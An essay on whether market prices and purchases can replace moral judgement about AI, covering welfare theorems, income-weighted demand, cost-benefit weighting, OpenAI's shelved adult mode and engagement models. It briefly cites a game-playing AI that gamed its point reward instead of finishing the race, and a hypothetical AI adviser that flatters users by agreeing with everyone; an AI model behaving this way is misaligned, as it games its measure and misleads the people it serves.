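# Economic incentives as a stand-in for human values: what markets measure, and whether they can replace moral judgement about AI

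## The claim that the economy shows what humanity wants

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist David McAllester (2026) describes an economy in which no human takes part in production, including its management. He writes that such an economy ought to supply people with what they want, as shown by what they buy. Economists have long treated markets as a way to find out what people want and get it made. People spend money on what they value and producers make what sells, so nobody has to draw up a list of what the public ought to have. McAllester likens this to democracy, with people voting on what gets produced by buying it. He counts production's response to those votes as a form of alignment between the economy and human value.

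Alignment is the degree to which a system, whether an AI or an institution, does what the people it serves want. AI developers put a good deal of effort into it, and they disagree about whose wants should count and who should decide. If purchases already answered those questions, much of the disagreement would seem unnecessary, and a developer could build whatever buyers reward without making separate ethical judgements. McAllester does not go that far. He notes that rich people have more votes in the market than poor people, whose needs are more pressing, and that prices would seem to reflect human value better if everyone had the same basic income. He sets the fairness questions aside to work on a mathematical model, and he leaves open whether an automated economy pursuing this goal might go wrong as it evolves.

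### The terms, on one purchase

A man who already owns a rake buys a petrol leaf blower for $150 because he ranks it above the rake. That ranking is a *preference* whatever his reason, be it a bad back or envy of a neighbour. The shopkeeper sees only the sale and infers the ranking from it. A preference inferred from what a person chooses or buys, rather than from what they say, is a *revealed preference*. The man would have paid up to $250. The most money a person would give up to get something is their *willingness to pay*, and it depends on their income as well as their desire. The retired woman next door hates raking more than he does but could not pay more than $60.

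*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person, and it can differ from how fully they get what they want. If raking was the only exercise the man got, or if the engine damages his hearing, he has what he wanted and is worse off for it. The noise also reaches the woman next door and a nurse down the street who sleeps during the day. Neither took part in the sale, and none of the $150 compensates them for the lost quiet. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction and is not included in its price.

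Now suppose the shopkeeper wants satisfied customers, finds satisfaction hard to measure, and pays her staff a bonus for each leaf blower they sell. Sales have become a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people pursue in place of the thing they care about. The proxy works well enough until the staff push leaf blowers on people who have no trees. AI designers have the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets that carried points, and it never finished the race.

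The man cannot tell from the machine's price whether he ought to run it at seven on a Sunday morning. To answer that, he would need a view he could defend to the nurse, with reasons she could dispute. This is *moral judgement*, a reasoned view of what ought to be done that is open to argument and considers people other than the person judging.

### Three claims that people run together

McAllester's sentence combines a description with a recommendation. The description is that purchases indicate what people want, and evidence could count against it. The recommendation is that an economy *should* provide whatever purchases indicate, which is a claim about what is right. Arguments about AI often add a third claim, that no one can control what happens. It helps to name each claim separately.

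- The *tracking claim* is descriptive: markets produce roughly what people want.
- The *substitution claim* is normative: market outcomes can therefore replace moral judgement in deciding how AI is built and used.
- The *inevitability claim* is a prediction: economic incentives settle how AI develops, whatever anyone judges to be right. It has defenders in print, who argue that the future of AI is already fixed.

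The "therefore" in the substitution claim is a large step, because even a perfect record of what people want would not settle whether they should have it. The last two claims are also in some tension, since if incentives settle everything, nobody has a decision left to hand over to the market.

OpenAI's plans for erotica show that what raises revenue can conflict with a company's own view of what serves its users. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Cleo Abram that OpenAI could do many things to "juice growth or revenue" that would be badly misaligned with its long-term goal of serving users. Pressed for an example, he said that the company had not yet put a "sex bot avatar" in its chatbot, ChatGPT. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* returned to the exchange two months later because Altman had by then announced erotica for verified adults.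 The billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were among the critics who objected. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after pushback from staff, investors and advisors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had opposed the plan unanimously. The age-check software misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, and ChatGPT had some 100 million under-age users a week. In September 2026 there was still no launch date, according to the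 Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026).

The demand here is real. Sexual material was among the biggest attractions of AI-generated images and text almost from the time they took off in 2022, according to Fortune (2025), and other companies were selling it before OpenAI made its announcement. Someone can accept that the market tracks what people want in this case and still think OpenAI was right to stop, because the age check would have let children through.

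A critic of the retreat might hold the substitution claim and argue that the advisers should not have overruled adults who were ready to pay. But this critic has to reject the inevitability claim, at least for this product, because the complaint is that some people's judgement blocked something buyers would have paid for. Altman defended the policy a little differently. He compared it to R-rated films, appealing to a boundary that society draws, and said that OpenAI would try to help users reach their long-term goals without being paternalistic. The belief that adults are entitled to choose for themselves is itself a moral judgement, and it does not depend on how well markets track what people want.

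Finally, a pessimist can accept the inevitability claim alone. On this view, erotic chatbots will spread because some seller will always take the money, even though many buyers will regret them and nobody ought to sell them. The shelving is evidence against this claim for one company, but weaker evidence about the industry, because rivals already had the product. It is also hard to tell whether conscience or money moved the company, since both seem to have favoured shelving. Investors reportedly thought the risks too large for a relatively small gain to the business, as Android Authority relayed.

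### Economic value as a yardstick

AI developers have used economic value to measure progress and sometimes usefulness, but hardly any of them explicitly claim that economic incentives can stand in for human values.

The best-known instance is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company's 2018 charter states its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others have proposed similar tests, several of which are collected in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024). Nils Nilsson suggested in 2005 that researchers measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed in 2023 to test whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months.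 *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes an "Economic Turing Test", which an AI agent passes if it does a job and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI.

There is a good reason to define AGI by economically valuable work. "Intelligence" is hard to pin down, whereas outsiders can check whether a machine does work that somebody pays for, and paid work matters to nearly everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, crediting earlier critics, object that the charter's wording makes a normative assumption that other kinds of work are less valuable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention caring for one's own children as something that people value and cannot fully trade. A nanny who spends an afternoon with a child is doing economically valuable work in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but the child's father is not when he does the same, so a machine's inability to replace him would not count against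 its being AGI under the charter's definition.

For a while, an economic test for AGI had legal force. OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft gave Microsoft commercial rights that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is what sellers keep, so it measures what buyers get even less directly. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 the companies made their remaining revenue-sharing payments independent of OpenAI's technical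 progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes the fair point that a criterion is not false because the party proposing it profits from a particular verdict, but it is less fit to serve as a public standard.

GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025, applies the idea in much finer detail. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. According to *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI started with the nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP, then chose the occupations in each that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of knowledge work. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience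 then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, valued each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. A seven-hour task, about the average length, is therefore valued at $210 where the median wage is $30 an hour and $420 where it is $60, regardless of how much good the work does.

Wages and GDP are used to choose the work in the test, but not to grade it. Experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and said which they preferred. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1 from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, did as well as the human or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons, though that figure is now out of date. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some work, including manual work and communication between people.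 Registered nurses are among the 44 occupations, but the test can cover only tasks like writing a care plan, not the hours a nurse spends at the bedside.

OpenAI's finance chief comes closest to treating money as the sign of usefulness. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that the company's ability to serve customers, "as measured by revenue", tracks the computing power available to it. Annualised revenue went from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, while computing capacity grew about as fast. Measuring service by revenue is ordinary business shorthand, and people do not usually keep paying for a tool that is no use to them. But Friar's own examples of what ChatGPT does for people include preparing for a doctor's visit, and somebody who does that on the free service adds to revenue mainly through advertisements,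 which the advertiser pays for. Revenue is probably a decent proxy for service over much of its range, but Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Abram about things that he thought would raise revenue and fail users.

Other researchers measure AI without reference to money. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would score systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults. It treats tests like GDPval as a complement, useful for predicting economic effects. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes more sharply between "human-level AI" and "economy-level AI", and measures only the former. On both views, economic measures can still legitimately be used to forecast how AI will affect paid work. A developer begins to move towards the substitution claim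 when it treats the same measures as showing what is worth building. OpenAI's leadership has said something close to the opposite. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants key decisions about AI to be made through "democratic processes" and egalitarian principles, not by AI labs alone.

### What to compare a market with

Every guide to what humanity wants is imperfect, so the imperfection of purchases is a weak objection on its own. Drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that no coherent measure of what is good for a society can rest only on each person's assessment of their own good. Somebody has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that judgement will conflict with some people's values. No procedure, including a market, can therefore serve everyone's values at once.

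Arguments about markets often rely on one of two unfair comparisons. Critics tend to compare the actual market, with its advertising and unequal incomes, with a wise, disinterested regulator. Defenders tend to compare the competitive market of the textbook with an actual legislature. A fair comparison looks at a real market and the real procedures that could replace it, and considers how each goes wrong and who is harmed. For AI, those procedures are mainly developers' own judgement, voting, public deliberation and law.

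If OpenAI had followed demand alone, it would presumably have launched the erotic chatbot with an age check that failed for roughly one child in eight. The company's judgement prevented that, but no user had elected the people who made the decision, they reversed their position within five months, and their decision did not bind OpenAI's competitors. A law could have bound them all, but it would probably have come later, and a majority that simply finds the product distasteful might have used it to ban something that does most adults no harm.

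## How prices combine people's wants, and how income weights them

Suppose families in a town begin to want an AI maths tutor in the evenings. The firm that runs it has enough computers for 1,000 hours a night. It charges $2 an hour, and families ask for 1,500 hours. Some would pay more rather than go without, so the firm raises its price, and others drop out. At $3, families want exactly 1,000 hours, so nobody has had to decide which children should get the tutor.

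The higher price also changes what firms do. Each hour costs the firm $1.80 to supply, so its profit has risen from 20 cents an hour to $1.20. To sell more hours, it outbids a studio for computers the studio was using to make animated advertisements. Other firms see the profit and start tutoring services. As hours become plentiful, the price falls back towards cost, and most of the families who dropped out return. The families have moved computers and engineers from advertising to tutoring simply by offering more money.

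This mechanism is the main reason to believe the tracking claim. But money affects the result from the first step. The families who dropped out at $3 were willing to pay the least, and some of them may have had the children who were furthest behind.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no official could do this job as well. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic for someone who knew everybody's preferences and every available resource, but what people know about the economy is scattered among them in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come free. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statisticians lose them because they have to lump together things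 that differ in place and quality.

Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who still needs to know something about the rest of the world, but surprisingly little. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive. Buyers use less of it, some switch to substitutes, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn, although hardly any of these people know what happened. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system, and producers to engineers who watch the hands of a few dials.

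Hayek was arguing against Oskar Lange, an economist who defended a form of market socialism, and he made fairly modest claims for real markets. He granted that prices work less well when they are rigid, and that their adjustments are probably never perfect. But he wrote that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features of the price system which even its fiercest critics valued, such as people's freedom to choose their own pursuits and use their own knowledge.

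That case does not depend on incomes being fair, and it weighs heavily against replacing markets with a plan. But prices let people act on little knowledge, which Hayek admired, and this is a drawback when the question is moral. A tinsmith who sees the price of tin rise does not know whether the new demand comes from a hospital or a yacht builder. Hayek thought it very significant that the cause does not matter to the tinsmith, and he was right for the purpose of saving tin. Someone judging whether the new use deserved the tin more than the old one would need to know the cause, and could not learn it from the price.

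Hayek also described the economic problem as serving ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". A mother knows how much she values tutoring compared with a holiday, but neither she nor anyone else in the market knows how much she values it compared with another mother. Buyers settle that comparison by bidding money.

### The two welfare theorems

To work out what an ideal market would achieve, economists start with *utility*, a number that represents how well an outcome satisfies a person's preferences. In 1954, Arrow and Debreu proved that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, using a model by the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. In this model, each consumer maximises utility, each producer maximises profit, and all treat prices as independent of their own choices. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which people want to buy just what others want to sell.

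According to *Irreducible Economies*, Kenneth Arrow proved two welfare theorems about competitive equilibria in 1951. The first is that every such equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off.

To prove this, suppose some other achievable outcome left one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gains would have bought her new bundle of goods if she could have afforded it, so it must cost more than her income. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, or they too could have bought something better. Together, the new bundles would therefore cost more than everyone's combined income. But all income comes from selling what people own and what firms produce, and firms have already chosen the most valuable production they can at those prices. No achievable outcome could be worth more,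 so the supposed improvement is impossible.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- People always want a little more of something.
- Everything that anybody cares about has a market and a price, so there are no externalities.
- Buyers know what they are buying.

The petrol leaf blower breaks the third condition, because the night nurse cares about quiet and nobody sells it to her.

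Even when all the conditions hold, efficiency is a weak standard. If one man owned every computer in the world and liked owning them, leaving them all with him would be Pareto efficient, because giving any to someone else would make him worse off.

Conversely, under the second welfare theorem, a competitive market will on its own reach any chosen Pareto efficient outcome, including a very equal one, if the government first redistributes what people own in the right way. This theorem needs more assumptions than the first. People must tend to prefer mixtures to extremes, and production must not become cheaper per unit as it grows. Software tends to break the second condition because it is expensive to write and cheap to copy. The redistribution must also use *lump-sum transfers*, which are payments and taxes that nobody can change by behaving differently.

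### McAllester's automated economy

McAllester's model of an economy without human workers builds on the work of the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich. In the model, natural resources arrive at a fixed rate, production processes turn goods into other goods in fixed proportions, and a plan sets the speed of each process. A plan is feasible if it never uses more of anything than the economy has. The objective is "consumption weighted by price", which is the amount of each good that consumers receive multiplied by its market price, added up across all goods. Each good's price is the one at which consumers buy exactly the amount on offer.

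Some goods have no such price because consumers never buy them. McAllester's example is an engine that a factory puts into a car. He gives these internal goods a price of zero in the objective. Each still has a *shadow price*, which is how much the objective would rise if the economy had one more unit of it.

In a small example economy, electricity comes from nature, and a data centre turns every two units of it into one computing hour. Consumers buy only tutoring and short films. An hour of tutoring takes one computing hour and sells for $4, and a film takes three and sells for $12. One more computing hour would allow one more hour of tutoring, so the shadow price of a computing hour is $4, and the shadow price of a unit of electricity is $2. At these prices every active process breaks even. The data centre turns $4 of electricity into $4 of computing, and a film uses $12 of computing and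 sells for $12. An old data centre that needs three units of electricity for each computing hour would use $6 of electricity to make $4 of computing, so it stays idle.

In McAllester's version of Kantorovich's theorem, a plan is optimal exactly when there are shadow prices, like these, at which every active process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. If films sold for $15, a film-maker would make a profit of $3. A planner's objective would rise by the same $3 if the planner gave up three hours of tutoring to make one more film. As more films came out, their price would fall until switching brought no further gain. McAllester concludes that central optimisation and profit-seeking agents are essentially equivalent.

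They are equivalent in their outcomes. The planner in the theorem already has a complete list of what every process uses and makes, and Hayek complained that economists who start from such a list assume the problem away. McAllester partly allows for this, writing that consumer prices change as production changes, so whoever runs the economy would have to measure them repeatedly.

The optimality is also only "first-order", meaning that no small change in the plan would raise the objective at current prices, though a larger change might. McAllester points out that the formula assigns a price of zero to a good consumers have never been offered, even if they would pay well for it once it was on sale. A plan could therefore be first-order optimal and still leave out something everybody would love.

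In an automated economy, an AI system that took the words "consumption weighted by price" literally could also go wrong by restricting supply to raise total spending. Suppose that 1,000 hours of tutoring sell for $4 each, and that 500 hours would sell for $10 each. Halving the supply would raise total spending from $4,000 to $5,000 while giving families less of what they want. A monopolist would halve it, but McAllester's condition avoids this by valuing each small change at the current price, as a small competitive firm would.

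Even when the goal is stated correctly, its prices depend on what consumers can afford. If people kept the same tastes but owned different shares of the economy, they would bid differently, which would change prices and therefore the best plan.

### What a competitive market maximises

The economist Takashi Negishi worked out how ownership enters. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everybody's utilities:

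a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here U₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is its weight. Each weight is the inverse of that person's *marginal utility of income*, the extra utility from one more dollar. So people who would gain a lot of utility from an extra dollar get a small weight.

A sensible shopper spends her money so that the last dollar brings her the same extra utility whatever she spends it on, and that amount is her marginal utility of income. One more unit of a good that costs $5 therefore adds about five times that amount. Negishi's weights divide this gain by her marginal utility of income, which gives 5, the price of the good. The same holds for every buyer, so a planner who used these weights would value one more unit equally whichever buyer received it, and would have no reason to move any from one buyer to another.

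Negishi's method of proof shows where the weights come from. It starts with any set of weights, finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum, and works out what each person's share would cost at the resulting prices. It then raises the weight of anyone whose share costs less than their income and lowers the weight of anyone whose share costs more. Negishi proved that some set of weights makes each person's share cost exactly their income. These weights fit the existing pattern of ownership, without regard to need or fairness. The proof assumes that people take prices as given, that an extra unit of goods never brings more utility than the one before, and that producers do not become more efficient as they grow.

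Two bidders make the effect visible. A has an income of $200,000 and B has $20,000. An AI service has one hour left to sell. The hour would raise A's utility by 0.002 and B's by 0.01, so B would gain five times as much. Assume that the utility each gets from money is the natural logarithm of their income, a common assumption on which a 1 percent rise means the same to rich and poor. A will bid up to the amount *b* at which paying would cancel the benefit:

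ln(200,000) − ln(200,000 − *b*) = 0.002

The solution is *b* = 200,000 × (1 − e^−0.002), or about $400. The same calculation for B gives about $199, so A gets the hour.

With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of income is 1 divided by income, so Negishi's weight is the person's income. A's gain counts for 0.002 × 200,000 = 400 and B's for 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, which are almost exactly their bids. If the same total income were divided equally, so that each had $110,000, and nothing else changed, A's highest bid would fall to about $220 and B's would rise to about $1,095. B would then get the hour, although neither of them would want it any more or less than before.

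The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note on Negishi's paper, concludes that the desires of those with the least need get the greatest weight. That is right if an extra dollar matters least to the rich, as the logarithmic assumption implies.

The weighting affects what developers build as well as who gets the last hour. Suppose a company can build either an assistant for a million people like A or one for a million people like B, with the same gains as before. If it charged each customer the most they would pay, it could earn about $400 million from the first group and $199 million from the second. If both assistants cost the same to build, the company will choose the first, which does a fifth as much good as the second.

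Competition can solve part of this problem. The auction had only one hour to sell, but sellers in most markets can supply more. If competition brings the price of an hour down to $5, A and B both buy one, despite B's low income. Income therefore has much less effect on who gets a cheap, plentiful service than on who gets a scarce one. But developers have to build a service before competition can lower its price, and they have a limited number of engineers and computers to build new ones.

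Another reply is that A's 0.002 and B's 0.01 may have no common unit, so nobody can say that B would gain more. Negishi's mathematics does not need a common unit, because multiplying one person's utility scale by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged. But the example does require that we can compare people's gains, at least roughly. Nineteenth-century economists were willing to make such comparisons, as HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts, and many concluded that incomes ought to be more equal because a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

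But anyone who refuses to compare gains between people also gives up the claim that markets maximise the total satisfaction of people's wants, because a total requires a common unit. They can still claim that markets are Pareto efficient, but Pareto efficiency is compatible with almost any distribution. Waldmann (2014) makes a similar point in *Welfare Economics* about the economist Greg Mankiw's textbook lesson that free markets lead to an equilibrium that maximises total benefit. Waldmann replies that claims about welfare and efficiency always rest on ethical assumptions. Adding up benefits in dollars means treating a dollar as equally important whoever has it.

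### Counting gains in money

Governments face the same problem whenever they add up the effects of a policy. Almost every policy makes someone worse off, so requiring Pareto improvements would rule out nearly everything. Economists usually apply a weaker test, the *Kaldor-Hicks test*, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay the compensation.

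Suppose that B already has the hour of AI service and a new rule would give it to A. B would need about $201 to be as well off as before, and the hour is worth about $400 to A, so the rule passes. If A pays B $300, both are better off. The rule still passes if A pays nothing, even though A then gains 0.002 and B loses 0.01.

One defence of the test is that a government makes thousands of decisions, and people who lose from one will win from another. That is persuasive if wins and losses fall more or less at random, but less so if they depend on willingness to pay, because people with little money would then repeatedly lose to richer people. Some have defended the test on stronger grounds, such as the judge Richard Posner, who treated wealth itself as an ethical standard.

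*Distributional weights* are the standard correction, and they undo Negishi's weights. An analyst multiplies each group's gains and losses by a number that is larger for poorer groups. *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) describes the aim as making a dollar of impact represent the same amount of welfare whatever the income of the person affected. In the two-bidder example, weights inversely proportional to income would count B's dollars ten times as heavily as A's. B's $199 would then outweigh A's $400 by about five to one, which is the true ratio of their gains.

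The United States adopted this approach for federal regulation in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Federal agencies normally express the costs and benefits of each option in dollars and look for the highest net benefit (McKenney, *Updating Circular A-4*). In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to this work, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). On 31 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025), and the office did so in February. In April its director, Russell Vought, also revoked the 2023 guidance on analysing federal programmes and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission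 and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

American agencies can still describe who gains and who loses from a rule, but the headline figure gives every dollar the same weight. In a November 2026 article that Speck (2026) excerpts in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that this equal weighting leaves out the whole purpose of some rules. If a rule makes more poor families eligible for a payment, for example, taxpayers provide what the families receive, so the two amounts cancel out and only the cost of the paperwork remains.

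Britain uses weights, though cautiously. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the finance ministry's guide to judging public spending, starts from market prices. It then allows analysts to multiply a group's gains and losses by a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of households, because a given income goes further for one person than for a family of four. They must show the weighted figures beside the unweighted ones. If redistribution is one of a proposal's aims, or its effects on different groups are highly significant, they should also estimate how the proposal would change each group's welfare. Under the guide, decision-makers should not rely on any single summary figure.

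The exponent, 1.3, stands for how quickly an extra pound loses its value as income rises. Estimates vary. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 from different sources, and uses 1.0 itself when it compares costs and benefits at different dates. The choice makes a large difference at the extremes:

| Group's income | Weight at 1.0 | Weight at 1.3 | Weight at 1.5 |
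|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 4.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| Half the median | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| The median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Twice the median | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Four times the median | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Besides the choice of exponent, critics dispute the weights' assumptions and effects. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's* argues that the American weights assumed identical utility functions for everyone and could be very wasteful when applied to property damage. Under the British formula, for example, preventing £1 million of flood damage to households on half the median income would count for more than preventing £5 million of damage to households on twice the median. Both groups would be better off if the richer households could pay the poorer ones £2 million to have the more expensive homes protected instead. The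 article also warns that the weighted value of protecting a life will differ between rich and poor unless willingness to pay for safety rises with income at just the rate needed to cancel the weights.

There are also practical difficulties. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) describe problems with the data and modelling, and suggest that agencies work with the National Science Foundation on example analyses for others to follow. Analysts must also find out who ends up with a benefit. A faster bus route through a poor district may seem to help the tenants who ride it, but if their landlords raise the rent, some of the benefit goes to the landlords. *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026), a study commissioned by Britain's Department for Transport, deals partly with this question.

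Leaving out weights is still not neutral. It gives everyone a weight of 1, which means assuming that £100 matters as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner, and hardly anybody believes that. The better argument for unweighted figures is that governments have a more effective way to help the cleaner.

### Redistribution as the reply

Many economists would say that the problem in the auction was B's income, and that a government should raise it directly, through taxes and transfers or a universal basic income, and leave prices alone.

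The example supports them more than it might seem to. Suppose a regulator reserves the hour for B because B would gain more from it than A would. B, on $20,000 a year, would rather have $300 than the hour, so forbidding him to sell it to A for that price does not help him. Weisbach (2024) describes a widely accepted result, associated with Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, that redistributing income through legal rules costs more than redistributing it through taxes and transfers. The usual explanation is that a rule favouring people with low incomes discourages earning, as an income tax does, and also steers goods away from the people who would pay most for them.

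Weisbach also points out that the result assumes the tax and transfer system will adjust to offset any change in the rules that makes incomes more or less equal. Several critics doubt that politics works that way, and conclude that legal rules should sometimes redistribute. In B's case, the regulator might leave the hour to the market because the legislature can send B a cheque. If the legislature never sends it, B gets neither the hour nor the money.

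Even modest redistribution can change how a market allocates goods. Suppose the government taxes both bidders at 20 percent and divides the proceeds equally as a basic income. The tax raises $44,000, so each receives $22,000, which leaves A with $182,000 and B with $38,000. A now bids up to about $364 and B up to about $378, so B gets the hour, even though A's income is still almost five times B's.

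That calculation assumes that A keeps earning $200,000 despite the tax. The second welfare theorem requires lump-sum transfers because other transfers can change how much people choose to earn. An equal basic income is a lump-sum payment, since nobody can get more of it by acting differently. The tax that funds it is not lump-sum, because A can pay less by working less. If A cut back to earning $170,000, each person's basic income would fall to $19,000 and the two of them together would have $30,000 less. A true lump-sum tax would have to depend on what A is *able* to earn, which the government cannot observe and A has reason to understate. In McAllester's economy nobody works, so a tax could not discourage work, although it might still discourage saving and investment.

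Redistribution in practice therefore causes some losses, and it cannot reach every outcome possible under the second theorem. These losses bear on how much to redistribute, but they would have to be very large to justify not redistributing at all. The theorem also requires competitive markets in everything people care about and no advantage to producing at a larger scale. These conditions may be harder to meet in an economy where advanced AI does most of the work.

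Even equal incomes would not give everyone's wants equal weight, because people differ in what they need. McAllester mentions differences in health. Suppose two people each have $110,000, but one has to spend $60,000 of it on medical care. If an hour of the AI service would raise her utility by 0.01, it is worth about $498 to her. The same hour would raise the healthy person's utility by only 0.005, but he bids about $549 because he has more money to spare. To correct for this, the government would have to pay people according to need, and so would have to decide what counts as a need.

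Redistribution also mostly stops at national borders. AI companies sell to the whole world, but no government taxes people in California to pay a basic income to people in Malawi. Anyone who says that the economy shows what *humanity* wants is therefore relying on bids weighted by incomes that no tax system comes close to equalising.

The second welfare theorem covers every efficient outcome, from the most equal to the most unequal, so it provides no basis for choosing among them. Prices cannot determine that choice either. The government cannot infer the right tax rate from the bids, because the bids depend on the rate it chooses. With a 10 percent tax instead of the 20 percent one, A would bid about $382 and B about $289, and A would get the hour again.

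## What a purchase shows about what the buyer wants

Both bidders in the auction between A and B were assumed to know what an hour of the AI service would do for them. Economists often make the same assumption when they infer a preference from a person's choice and treat the person as better off for getting what they preferred. Either inference can be wrong, even when people have equal incomes.

Suppose a woman pays $30 a month for an AI adviser and uses it to talk through quarrels at work. She may want an impartial opinion and believe she is getting one, when the adviser agrees with everybody. She may prefer a human counsellor who has a six-month waiting list, in which case her payment shows only that she prefers the adviser to waiting. She may open the app at midnight after resolving to go to sleep. She may have subscribed only because all her colleagues had one and she was afraid of falling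 behind. Or a year of agreement may have put her off friends who argue back. She would then really prefer the adviser, but that would not show that it had been good for her.

Competition can often correct buyers' false beliefs and give them better alternatives. A restaurant that serves bad food loses its customers, and a rival can open next door. This works less well for advice, because someone advised not to apologise after a quarrel never finds out how an apology would have gone.

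### People who want to use less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl because the guest seemed to like them, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

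They turn this into a model, which we can apply to somebody watching videos in an app. She has an impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next video if it enjoyed the last one. She also has a thoughtful self, which decides whether to open the app and, when impulse is not in control, whether to leave. A video she wants to watch gives her a benefit *v*, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each video there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, there is a probability *p* each time that impulse keeps her for another video anyway. On average:

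videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Suppose that *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
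| Much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The app's owner sees ten videos per visit in both of the last two cases, and cannot tell from that number whether the viewer gains a lot or nothing. If the owner kept making the videos harder to stop watching, the owner would see viewing rise steadily until the viewer gave up the app.

The owner in this model has no interest in profit and only wants to make the viewer happy, but mistakenly treats viewing time as a record of what she wants. More compulsive videos can still leave her better off if they are also better videos. If *v* rose to 2.4 as *p* rose to 0.5, her net benefit would go up from 5 to 6.

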